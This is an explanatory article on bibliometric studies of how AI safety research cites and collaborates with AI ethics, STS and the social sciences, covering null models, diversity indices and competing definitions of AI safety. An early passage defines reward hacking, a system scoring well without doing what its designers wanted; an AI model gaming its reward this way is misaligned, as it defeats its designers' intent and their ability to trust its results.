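# Citation analyses of how AI safety research engages with AI ethics and social science

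## The accusation and the ways of testing it

Citation analyses of AI safety research measure how much it draws on neighbouring fields, chiefly AI ethics and the social sciences. They bear on a common complaint that AI safety researchers ignore older scholarship on technology and society, then rediscover its ideas without credit. The studies count different things, including shared authors, passing mentions and shared vocabulary, but people sometimes quote all the results as if they measured citations.

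### The fields

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, especially through loss of control, misuse or failure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

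AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018. Typical subjects are biased algorithms, facial recognition, and people who cannot appeal against automated decisions. According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system does harm, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical arrangements that reproduce old inequalities.

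Science and technology studies (STS) is the social-scientific and historical study of how people make and use science and technology. Much of it argues against technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and society merely adapts. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says STS scholars had recognized more than four decades earlier that every technological system is political and needs public deliberation. AI ethics has roots in STS, so a safety paper that cites FAccT papers may draw on some STS indirectly. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace AI safety itself back to technology ethics, STS and safety engineering. They point to classic works in those fields but don't show which safety researchers read them.

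None of these boundaries is firm. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI now means much more than it does in safety science, the discipline that studies accidents and their prevention. If the word includes bias and privacy, AI ethics becomes part of AI safety, and the accusation of neglect becomes hard even to state.

### The accusation

An early call for more social science came from within AI safety. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from a plan then current at OpenAI, where both worked, to ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better, train a model on their replies, and use that model to steer an AI system. The plan depends on replies that can be distorted by people's biases, limited knowledge and limited time to think. Machine learning in 2019 was too weak to show how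 such a scheme would go wrong in a realistic argument about values, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments using only people. In debate, one alignment method, two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell suggested replacing the AI systems with people and studying when the judge gets it right. They thought most safety researchers lacked the training to design such experiments. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists to do this work full time.

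Irving and Askell wanted experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists, along with people from the neighbouring fields of neuroscience and law. Their list did not include sociology, anthropology or STS. They also said they would focus mainly on the values of a single person, because that case was already hard enough.

Four years later, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) called instead for a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system together with the people, organisations and politics around it. Writing in *Science* as Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. That November, Seth Lazar co-organised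 a meeting at Stanford to put safety researchers in conversation with researchers on fairness and accountability (described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

"More social science" can therefore mean more experiments on people or more attention to institutions. A safety paper that cites a lot of psychology would answer Irving and Askell's call but do very little to answer Lazar and Nelson's. Even the narrower call has gone largely unanswered, as Bo and colleagues describe studies with human subjects as still rare in research on AI safety and ethics. Anyone counting "social science" citations has to specify which disciplines they include, because the choice can decide the result.

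Other writers have put the complaint more sharply. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises most AI safety research for working on the reliability of components, whereas systems safety, an older branch of engineering, has long considered organisations and their cultures. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examined two scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, and concluded that the scenarios use sociology, economics, history and other disciplines "only superficially". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that when the two fields stay separate, ideas from one can be "rediscovered" in the other without cross-citation. They do not measure how often this happens.

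*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism published by Transformer, reports that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, also make the charge of rediscovery. They complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. If they are right, part of what looks like disdain for social science may be a more general habit of reading mostly within one's own field. A study that looks only at citations to AI ethics can't separate the two explanations.

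### Three claims in one

The accusation conflates three claims. The *citation claim* is that safety papers seldom cite AI ethics, STS or the social sciences. The *use claim* is that they seldom use ideas from those fields. The *debt claim* is that they take ideas from those fields without crediting them.

A paper can cite work without using it much. For example, Irving and Askell's own paper cites one of the best-known works in AI ethics, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study showing that commercial gender classifiers failed on black women up to 34% of the time. Irving and Askell use it to show that no one can write down human values as simple rules, since a rule mentioning gender would need a system able to recognise gender. They do not discuss what the result means for fairness. A reference count would score their paper the same as one that built its whole method on Buolamwini and Gebru's.

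A paper can also use an idea without citing its source, because ideas spread through conversation, textbooks and common vocabulary. The debt claim, that safety research owes unacknowledged ideas to science and technology studies (STS), concerns this kind of use. It is in tension with the use claim, that safety researchers hardly ever use ideas from STS, because they can't owe the field many ideas if they rarely use any. A critic can hold both claims by saying that safety research takes a few ideas from STS and neglects the rest, but then the critic needs to name the ideas it takes.

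"Rediscovery" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a safety researcher who has read no sociology works out in 2024 something that sociologists published in 1985. The sociologists have priority, and the researcher has wasted some time and should have searched harder. But the new work doesn't depend on the old, so there is no intellectual debt in the strict sense. There would be a debt if the researcher had got the idea from a colleague who had read the sociologists. The researcher's paper could be word for word the same in both cases, including the reference list.

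### What a study can count

Five measures are available, and they bear on the claims unequally.

| Measure | What the study counts | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference lists | References from safety papers to works in the other field | Citation claim |
| Co-authorship | Papers that people from both fields wrote together | None directly |
| Mentions in the text | Papers that name the other field or its works, however briefly | Citation claim, loosely |
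| Similarity of wording | Words or meanings that the two sets of papers share | None directly |
| Close reading | Concepts and arguments that a reader recognises | Use claim; debt claim if there is evidence of transmission |

Reference lists are the obvious evidence for the citation claim, but using them raises practical problems. Someone has to assign every cited work to a field, and a book on the politics of algorithms may belong to three. Much of the thinking in AI safety also happens in places without formal reference lists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four channels through which the community develops and passes on its ideas: research papers, online community-building, forecasting and prize competitions.

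Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because it is cleaner data than citations, which they considered a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive one another's ideas. They also wanted to measure active collaboration. They say their results concern social and institutional separation and do not necessarily mean that no ideas pass between the two communities. Researchers who have never written together may still read each other's work regularly. This distinction is easily lost in retelling. For example, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) twice describes the co-authorship result as "citation homophily", which Roytburg and Miller did not measure.

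Mentions are easy to collect now that a language model can read thousands of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one to record whether each paper referred to the other field at all, and to grade the depth of engagement from 1 to 4, where a passing citation is graded 2. The yes-or-no count is evidence for the claim about citation, while the grades give some evidence about use, to the extent that the model's grading can be trusted.

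A different test measures similarity of wording. A program turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then averages the closeness of every safety paper to every ethics paper. A high score shows that the fields write about similar things, but not that either drew on the other, because both may be responding to the same new chatbot. A low score is ambiguous too, since fields often have separate names for related problems. For example, Roytburg and Miller pair "transparency" in AI ethics with "interpretability" in AI safety, and both terms concern the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its output.

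The remaining method is to read the papers. Jedlička objects to particulars of the two scenarios, for instance that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse and don't allow for people who notice the trend and organise against it. Counting references could not have revealed this, and a long bibliography would not answer the objection. But close reading covers few papers and depends on the judgement of a reader who usually has a view already. Even a good reading can't establish the debt claim without evidence that the idea passed from one group to the other, such as an acknowledgement, a shared seminar or an early draft.

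### Observed against expected

A raw percentage from any of these measures means little without a baseline. Homophily, for example, is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose 80% of the links in a co-authorship network covering two fields join people from the same field. If the fields are equal in size, random pairing would give about 50%, so 80% would show strong separation. But if one field supplies 90% of the people, random pairing would give about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so 80% would show slightly more mixing than chance.

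Real networks are more uneven than this, so researchers use a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what chance alone would produce. One kind keeps every link in place and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the people. Another keeps each person's number of links but shuffles whom they link to, which tests whether a few very prolific authors could produce the pattern on their own. Researchers repeat the shuffle many times (Roytburg and Miller ran 1,000) and count how often a random network is as divided as the real one. In one of Roytburg and Miller's tests, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

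The same reasoning applies to references. Divide the observed share of references that go to a field by the share one would expect:

ratio = observed share ÷ expected share

A ratio of 1 means that the field gets the attention expected for its size, and a ratio below 1 means that it gets less. Suppose a hundred safety papers contain 5,000 references, of which 100 (2%) are to AI ethics, and the relevant literature contains 40,000 papers, of which 2,000 (5%) are on AI ethics. If the references were drawn at random from that literature, 250 would be to AI ethics on average. The ratio is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, so AI ethics gets two-fifths of the expected attention.

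Everything now hangs on the words "relevant literature". Keep the same hundred papers and the same references, and change only the pool:

| Relevant literature | AI ethics as share of the pool | Safety references that fall in the pool | Share of those that go to AI ethics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (400,000 papers) | 0.5% | 5,000 | 2% | 4 |
| AI research (40,000 papers) | 5% | 5,000 | 2% | 0.4 |
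| Work on the social effects of AI (8,000 papers) | 25% | 400 | 25% | 1 |

Safety researchers cite AI ethics four times as often as chance would predict when the comparison pool is all of computer science, but less often than chance when the pool is AI research. When the pool is limited to research on the social effects of AI, they cite AI ethics exactly as often as chance would predict. Only 400 of their references fall in this pool, and a quarter of those go to AI ethics. All three results are correct, so a critic and a defender could each honestly report the one that supports their case. The narrowest comparison shows that safety researchers don't neglect AI ethics in particular when they write about society, and the comparison with AI research shows that they seldom write about society.

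Whatever the pool, a ratio below 1 is to be expected between almost any two fields, because specialists mostly cite their own specialty. The accusation is that AI safety is worse than its neighbours, so the expected share has to come from comparable papers, such as machine learning papers from the same years that have nothing to do with safety. If 1% of those papers' references are to AI ethics, then the 2% in the example is double the usual rate, and the complaint should be directed at AI research in general.

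## How AI research as a whole draws on the social sciences

Several studies have measured how often AI papers refer to work outside computer science. None separates AI safety from other AI research, so they can't test the accusation directly, but they provide a baseline.

### The turn towards computer science

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes the longest view, tracing references to and from AI papers from 1950 onwards. Its data came from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a map of scholarship that software agents build from publications on the web (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Microsoft Academic Graph*). Early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. Rahwan, who co-wrote the study, adds in *evolution of AI* that AI research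 came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. So when Irving and Askell asked for psychologists in 2019, they wanted to renew a connection that had been weakening for years.

The early links should be interpreted with some caution. Few people worked on AI in the 1950s, so a handful of papers could make a link to geography or art look strong.

Frank and colleagues also found that other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. Social scientists were especially unlikely to cite work from industry. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank worried about this because industrial laboratories were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research. AI researchers also made their work harder for outsiders to follow by publishing at specialised conferences. Both sides therefore contributed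 to the separation of the 2010s. These results predate the spread of large language models and the social research that followed it.

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 3.1 million citations made by 76,745 natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 1965 and 2022. The papers came from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. A program assigned each cited paper to one or more of 23 fields, with 86% accuracy. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

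To put the spread into one number, Wahle and colleagues used a Citation Field Diversity Index:

CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, and the sum runs over all 23 fields. The index is the chance that two citations drawn at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to the same field and close to 1 if the citations are spread evenly across the fields. A set of papers that sends 80% of its citations to computer science and 20% to linguistics scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

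According to the abstract, NLP's index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, 0.31 is the score for citations that NLP *receives*, and the score for citations it makes fell by 0.18, which would leave it at about 0.40. The formula supports the lower figure, because if 83% of citations go to one field, the index cannot be above 1 − 0.83², or 0.31, unless the authors averaged over papers or years in some other way. With either figure, NLP became much less diverse, while the average index across the 23 fields rose by 0.08.

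NLP papers also cite each other more than they used to. The share of their citations going to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020, though by 2022 it had only reached the average for the 23 fields. There was little NLP to cite in 1980, and Wahle and colleagues concede that the field's growth may explain part of the trend, but they point out that other fields have grown without narrowing in the same way.

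### Does NLP avoid sociology in particular?

Wahle and colleagues report how many papers each field has produced, so we can compute an observed-to-expected ratio for its citations. A ratio of 1 means that a field is cited as often as its size predicts. The last column of this table excludes computer science from both the pool of papers and the citations.

| Field | Share of all papers | Share of NLP's citations | Ratio | Ratio without computer science |
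|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.2% | 81.8% | 11 | – |
| Linguistics | 0.4% | 7.6% | 18 | 92 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Psychology | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 2.6 |

NLP researchers cite sociology about half as often as its size would predict, but they seem to have no particular aversion to it. They cite little from any field outside computer science except linguistics, so medicine, chemistry and history are under-cited too. When they cite work from outside computer science, they choose sociology more than twice as often as chance would predict.

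Wahle and colleagues found that NLP gives psychology 2.6% of its citations, which is 5.0 percentage points below the average across 23 fields. That average must therefore be about 7.6%, though some of it comes from psychologists citing each other, at a rate no outside field could match.

### A study that found the opposite

A more recent study seems to contradict all this. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and mid-2024 and concluded that AI research has come to depend more on other disciplines.

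The two results are compatible because "other disciplines" means something different in each. Li and colleagues measured diversity with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of a paper's citations in subject k. Like Wahle's index, entropy rises when citations are spread more evenly. But the subjects are narrow, such as computer vision or signal processing, and the calculation includes the papers that cite a given paper as well as the ones it cites.

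AI papers can become more diverse on Li and colleagues' entropy measure without citing any more social science, so their result doesn't show whether AI papers are citing more of it. A paper with 80% of its citations in artificial intelligence and 20% in sociology has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A paper with a quarter of its citations in each of artificial intelligence, computer vision, signal processing and information systems has an entropy of 1.39. On Wahle's index, which treats computer science as a single field, the first paper scores 0.32 and the second 0.

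### Few works, lightly used

An average share also doesn't show how many different works researchers cite. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explainable AI, the attempt to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Philosophers have long argued about what counts as an explanation, yet when the computer science papers in the collection cite philosophy, ten works receive 32% of the citations. In law, a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*, receives 44.4%, though the percentages Jacovi gives for law are consistent with a total of just 54 citations, 24 of them to that article. In psychology, the ten most cited works receive less than 7%, about the same as in computer science itself.

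Researchers in a field can cite philosophy regularly and still know only a small part of it, because repeating a few standard references from paper to paper is enough to keep the citation rate high. Jacovi found that computer scientists cite considerably different philosophy papers from those cited by philosophers of explainable AI.

Jacovi's lists also show how unreliable field labels can be. The ten "philosophy" works include *The Book of Why* and *Causality: Models, Reasoning and Inference*, both by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist. The "psychology" list includes a technical paper on attribution methods for neural networks. The database also makes the opposite error. It files *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences*, a review that brings findings from social science to AI researchers, under computer science. Someone who learned social psychology from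 that review and cited it would add nothing to the count of social science citations.

*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines NLP and machine learning papers that mention democracy. Political science receives 5.8% of their references and sociology 4.1%, about four times sociology's share in NLP generally. A minority of the papers accounts for much of these averages. Of the 489 papers, 181 cite nothing from outside their discipline and another 88 cite exactly one such work, so more than half cite at most one. Only nine cite political science or economics for background, methods and results, and the authors confirmed that these nine discuss democracy meaningfully.

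A paper that cites many works from other fields may still make little use of them. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) studied 2,031 papers that combine NLP with computational social science, the study of social questions with large datasets and software. They classified each citation by its purpose and its place in the paper, then combined the two into a score from 1 (little engagement) to 5 (deep engagement). A citation scores low if it only appears in a list of related work and high if the cited finding changes the paper's method. For example, researchers studying depression kept pronouns in their data because psychologists had found that depressed people use them differently.

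Of 34,956 pairs of a paper and a work it cites, 64.1% got the lowest score and only about 2.4% got a 4 or 5. Authors generally engaged more deeply with work from their own discipline, which tended to supply their methods, while work from other disciplines more often supported a claim or supplied a definition. The scoring is automatic and fairly rough. In tests, it matched the human score exactly 56% of the time and was off by about half a point on average, which is accurate enough to show the overall pattern but not to judge a single paper.

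Shallow citation is therefore common even among researchers who work on social questions, and most of their citations to their own field are shallow too. If a study finds that safety papers cite AI ethics only in passing, it still has to show that they cite other literature in more depth.

### Who writes about society

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, asked who writes the AI research that deals with social concerns. They counted authors' backgrounds and did not look at references, so their results are not citation evidence.

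The researchers collected 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024, in the categories for artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. Annotators marked about 1,000 sentences as societal or not, and the researchers used these to train a classifier, which scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1). They then ran it on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all the papers. The label "societal" is broad, covering fairness, safety and privacy as well as health care, climate change and misinformation. Under the annotation instructions, even a brief mention of political tweets as data qualifies.

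Markus and colleagues determined each author's background from everything that author had published. They labeled an author with one broad area if at least 90% of the author's papers were in it, and with two areas otherwise. They then sorted each paper into one of four team types based on its authors' labels.

| Team type | Average share of societal sentences in a paper | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share of all societal sentences, 2024 |
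|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists and engineers only | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanists, but no natural or medical scientists | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| With natural or medical scientists, but no social scientists or humanists | 13.2% | 25.3% (with the type below) | 25.0% (with the type below) |
| With authors from all three areas | 12.5% | (in the row above) | (in the row above) |

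The third and fourth types appear together because their combined share is what remains after subtracting the other two. It hardly changed, so almost the whole shift was from teams with social scientists to teams made up only of computer scientists. Despite the fall from 25.7% to 3.8%, social scientists may have contributed to more than 3.8% of this writing in 2024, because teams with authors from all three areas also include social scientists or humanists and are counted in the remaining 25.0%.

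The paper appears to misstate how common interdisciplinary teams are. The text reports that their share held steady at about 75%, but the caption of the accompanying figure reports that computer-science-only teams wrote the majority of papers in every year. The other results support the caption. Computer-science-only teams have the lowest rate of societal sentences of the four team types, so they could hardly have produced 71.2% of those sentences if they had written only a quarter of the papers. The 75% is almost certainly the share of computer-science-only teams, which would make the interdisciplinary share about 25%.

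With that correction, the trend looks less dramatic. Computer-science-only teams wrote about three-quarters of the papers throughout. They produced only 49.0% of the societal sentences in 2014, but by 2024 their share of these sentences nearly matched their share of papers. Teams with social scientists wrote a shrinking share of all papers, which explains part of the decline in their share of societal sentences.

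Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons. Conferences began to ask for statements about social impact, and AI research moved from basic methods to applications. Computational social science also grew, and some of the social scientists who seem to be missing may work in that field but be counted as computer scientists because of where they publish.

The results make it less plausible that technical researchers are uninterested in social questions, which is one reading of the accusation. By 2024 they were writing most of the discussion of these questions in AI papers, mostly without social scientists as co-authors.

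### What to expect of a safety paper

On this evidence, AI safety may well share its low citation of social science with AI research in general. The evidence does not justify extending this conclusion to computer science as a whole, because NLP papers cite computer science more heavily than computer science papers do. The share of citations going to computer science is 73.9 percentage points above the average across fields for NLP, but only 32.6 points above it for computer science itself. These figures imply that about 40% of citations in computer science papers are to their own field, compared with more than 80% of citations in NLP papers. Many of the other citations in computer science papers presumably go to engineering and mathematics, so computer science may not cite much more social science than NLP does.

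These studies use field labels such as "sociology" and "psychology", which can show how much social science AI researchers cite. They provide very little evidence of how often an ordinary AI paper cites AI ethics, because a FAccT paper on biased algorithms would often count as computer science.

The figures give a rough idea of how much social science to expect in a safety paper. If a technical safety paper with 50 references followed the NLP average, it would have about one reference to psychology and half a reference to sociology, so it would be unremarkable for such a paper to cite no sociology. At the rates in the papers that mention democracy, it would have about three references to political science and two to sociology. That is a fairer standard for a safety paper with predictions about how governments, companies or voters will respond to advanced AI, though many of the democracy papers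 fall short of it.

Being typical of AI research only partly excuses AI safety. Wahle and colleagues regard NLP's low figures as a failing of the field, since researchers can choose what they read and cite. A critic of AI safety could accept every number here and still argue that safety researchers have less excuse than machine translation researchers, because some central arguments in AI safety depend on how institutions behave under pressure.

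## Surveys that count ethics as part of AI safety

Researchers have to decide which papers count as AI safety before they can analyze the citations in them. Four published counts of the field range from 383 papers to about 56,000. Some of the spread comes from covering different years and databases, but the counts also differ in whether they include research on fairness and bias. If that research is part of AI safety, a safety paper that cites it is citing its own field, and part of the gap critics see between AI safety and AI ethics disappears by definition.

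### Searching by keyword

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) divide the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. They place fairness within technical safety, alongside value alignment and reward hacking, as a problem of specifying what a system is for.

They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar with a separate query for each topic, covering 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They give no total, but "machine learning" alone appears 3,052 times among the papers' keywords, so the collection probably contains at least that many documents.

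The queries don't match the scheme very well. The AI ethics query searches for "AI ethics" and "machine ethics", but also for "friendly AI" and for "existential risk" combined with "AI". A paper on human extinction could therefore count as AI ethics, so the reported growth of AI ethics mixes the two literatures contrasted in the accusation. The fairness query requires the word "ethics", so it misses technical papers on fairness that don't use it.

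Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also started from keywords. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose titles, abstracts or author keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a system's life cycle, such as "design" or "train". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations to related work. Then they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

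The largest group of these papers deals with noise and outliers, for instance in classifiers that have to learn from mislabelled examples. The papers on existential risk fall into the smallest of the eight risk types. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence against equating AI safety with existential risk, but some of the breadth comes from their method. A search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data whatever the field is like, and, as they acknowledge, their sources leave out the forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens. The search also has no term for fairness or bias, so it extends AI safety much more towards engineering than towards AI ethics.

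### Clustering by citation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains a map of science built from citations. An algorithm groups papers that are closely linked by citations, so a cluster is roughly a set of papers that draw on the same literature, whatever their authors call their subject. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses this map to find research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback.

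They first listed 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 after reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers per cluster. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. By their estimates of relevance, roughly 12,700 of these concern one of the three areas, or 12,400 using the lower figures their appendix gives for two clusters.

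Toner and Acharya treat AI safety as mainly technical research, as opposed to legal, political or social research, and have no category for fairness. Their total also excludes a cluster of 1,268 papers, described in an appendix, because it isn't mainly technical. That cluster includes two of the field's best-known texts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as well as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. An analysis of the references in the other eight clusters would reveal a lot about adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) but very little about the writers critics usually have in mind.

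Clusters like these are a poor basis for testing the citation claim, because the algorithm draws borders between them where citations are sparse. Anyone who counts citations across those borders will therefore find few. A fair test has to select papers another way, such as by their content.

### Training a classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, counts AI safety articles in its Research Almanac. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes AI safety as research on making AI systems work as intended, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, undesired bias, and implementing "specific, defined conceptions" of fairness. The definition normally excludes theoretical or normative arguments about what fairness is, and public policy research is less likely to qualify.

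ETO calls this definition "broad by design", but it covers only part of AI ethics. It includes methods for equalising error rates between men and women but excludes arguments about whether equal error rates are just.

To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. A second group, using the same definition, independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first in 75% of cases. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the team then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained a classifier on those labels. In testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier marked as AI safety were AI safety articles (precision), and it found 79.8% of all the AI safety articles (recall).

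ETO's first count, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and listed algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable research clusters. Two years earlier, Toner and Acharya, at the same centre, had published a count that covered neither topic. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and gives their share as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000.

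If the error rates from testing hold for the whole database, about 41,000 of the 56,000 articles are about AI safety, and the classifier missed another 10,000. These errors largely cancel out in the total, but a citation study would still include the references of some 15,000 articles on other topics.

### One paper under five definitions

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training a model that is both fair and robust. Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 80% of men and 40% of women. Disparate impact, one measure of fairness, divides the lower rate by the higher, so the model scores 0.5, where 1 is perfectly fair. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, makes unfairness harder to correct. In the paper's toy example with ten applicants, changing the labels of two men lowered a fair classifier's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6.

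The method trains the model against two other programs. One tries to infer a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the model's predictions, and the other tries to distinguish those predictions from trusted data. Training the model to defeat both makes its predictions less dependent on the sensitive attribute and more consistent with the trusted data.

Roh and colleagues cite research on fairness and on data poisoning. One reference is a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues on equalized odds, a fairness measure that compares error rates between groups. Whether this reference crosses from AI safety into AI ethics depends on how AI safety is defined.

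The table below adds a fifth, much narrower definition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to assign each of 69,290 conference papers to one class. Its AI safety class covers only work on the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on robustness and explanation for ordinary models goes into a separate reliability class. The study classified 2,182 papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics.

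| Definition | *FR-Train* | Equalized odds paper | Does the reference cross from safety to ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | AI safety | AI safety | No |
| ETO | AI safety | AI safety | No |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Probably AI safety, since its abstract contains "robust" | Outside, unless it uses one of their search terms | Probably |
| Toner and Acharya | AI safety if its citations place it in the cluster on data poisoning | Outside | Only if *FR-Train* is in that cluster |
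| Silva and Oduro | AI ethics or reliability | AI ethics | No, because it doesn't start in AI safety |

The first row applies Juric and colleagues' scheme but not their search, which stopped at 2019. Their fairness query might have missed *FR-Train* anyway, because the paper's abstract doesn't contain the word "ethics". The answer under ETO's definition would change if Roh and colleagues had cited a philosopher's argument about what fairness requires. Roytburg and Miller probably wouldn't have had to choose between the two fields, since they label a paper "mixed" if it contains keywords from both.

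These decisions can change a percentage greatly. Suppose there are 90 papers on alignment and 10 papers like *FR-Train*, each with 50 references, and the only AI ethics research they cite is on fairness. Fairness research accounts for 1% of the references in the alignment papers (45 of 4,500) and 40% of those in the other ten (200 of 500).

If the ten papers fall outside AI safety, 1% of the references in safety papers are to AI ethics. If the ten count as AI safety but pure fairness research doesn't, the figure is 4.9% (245 of 5,000). If fairness research counts too, the figure drops to zero, because all 245 references are then to work within AI safety. With the same references, widening the definition first makes safety researchers look almost five times as attentive to AI ethics, and then makes them appear to ignore it.

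### Which definition to use

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue on philosophical grounds for a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On this view, bias, privacy and misinformation belong to AI safety as much as loss of control does. They argue that the label matters because the borders of a discipline influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult. If everyone regarded bias as a safety topic, a safety researcher who knew nothing about it would look badly trained.

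Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from another angle and mislead the public about what the field does. They add that it could turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general.

Silva and Oduro are severe critics of AI safety, but they deliberately chose the narrow definition because it matches the risks that most AI companies' safety frameworks treat as grounds for action, and they wanted to find out what research under it leaves out. A broader definition would have counted fairness papers as safety papers and hidden the omission.

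Their rules class research on social bias in language models as AI ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. They acknowledge that these rules partly account for their finding that safety papers rarely discuss race. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary used in each abstract, regardless of its class, and found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. Citation studies could use a similar check by reporting how often papers cite particular works on fairness, whichever field those works belong to.

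The narrow definition is better for testing the accusation, because the accusation concerns what safety researchers do and a study of it should follow their practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept of AI safety that researchers profess from the one that guides their use of the term. They think many safety researchers would accept the broad conception if asked, but they report that the field often treats work on bias as marginal or as not safety research at all. Someone could accept the narrow definition for this purpose and still agree that the field ought to define itself more broadly.

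Even a narrow definition selects papers by subject, but the critics are often talking about a community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, classified 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, with separate classes for fairness and reliability. It counted 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety, of which only about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. The search missed some links, but most of the papers probably came from researchers outside that network. Critics who mean the people around those organisations would need to select papers by author as well as by subject.

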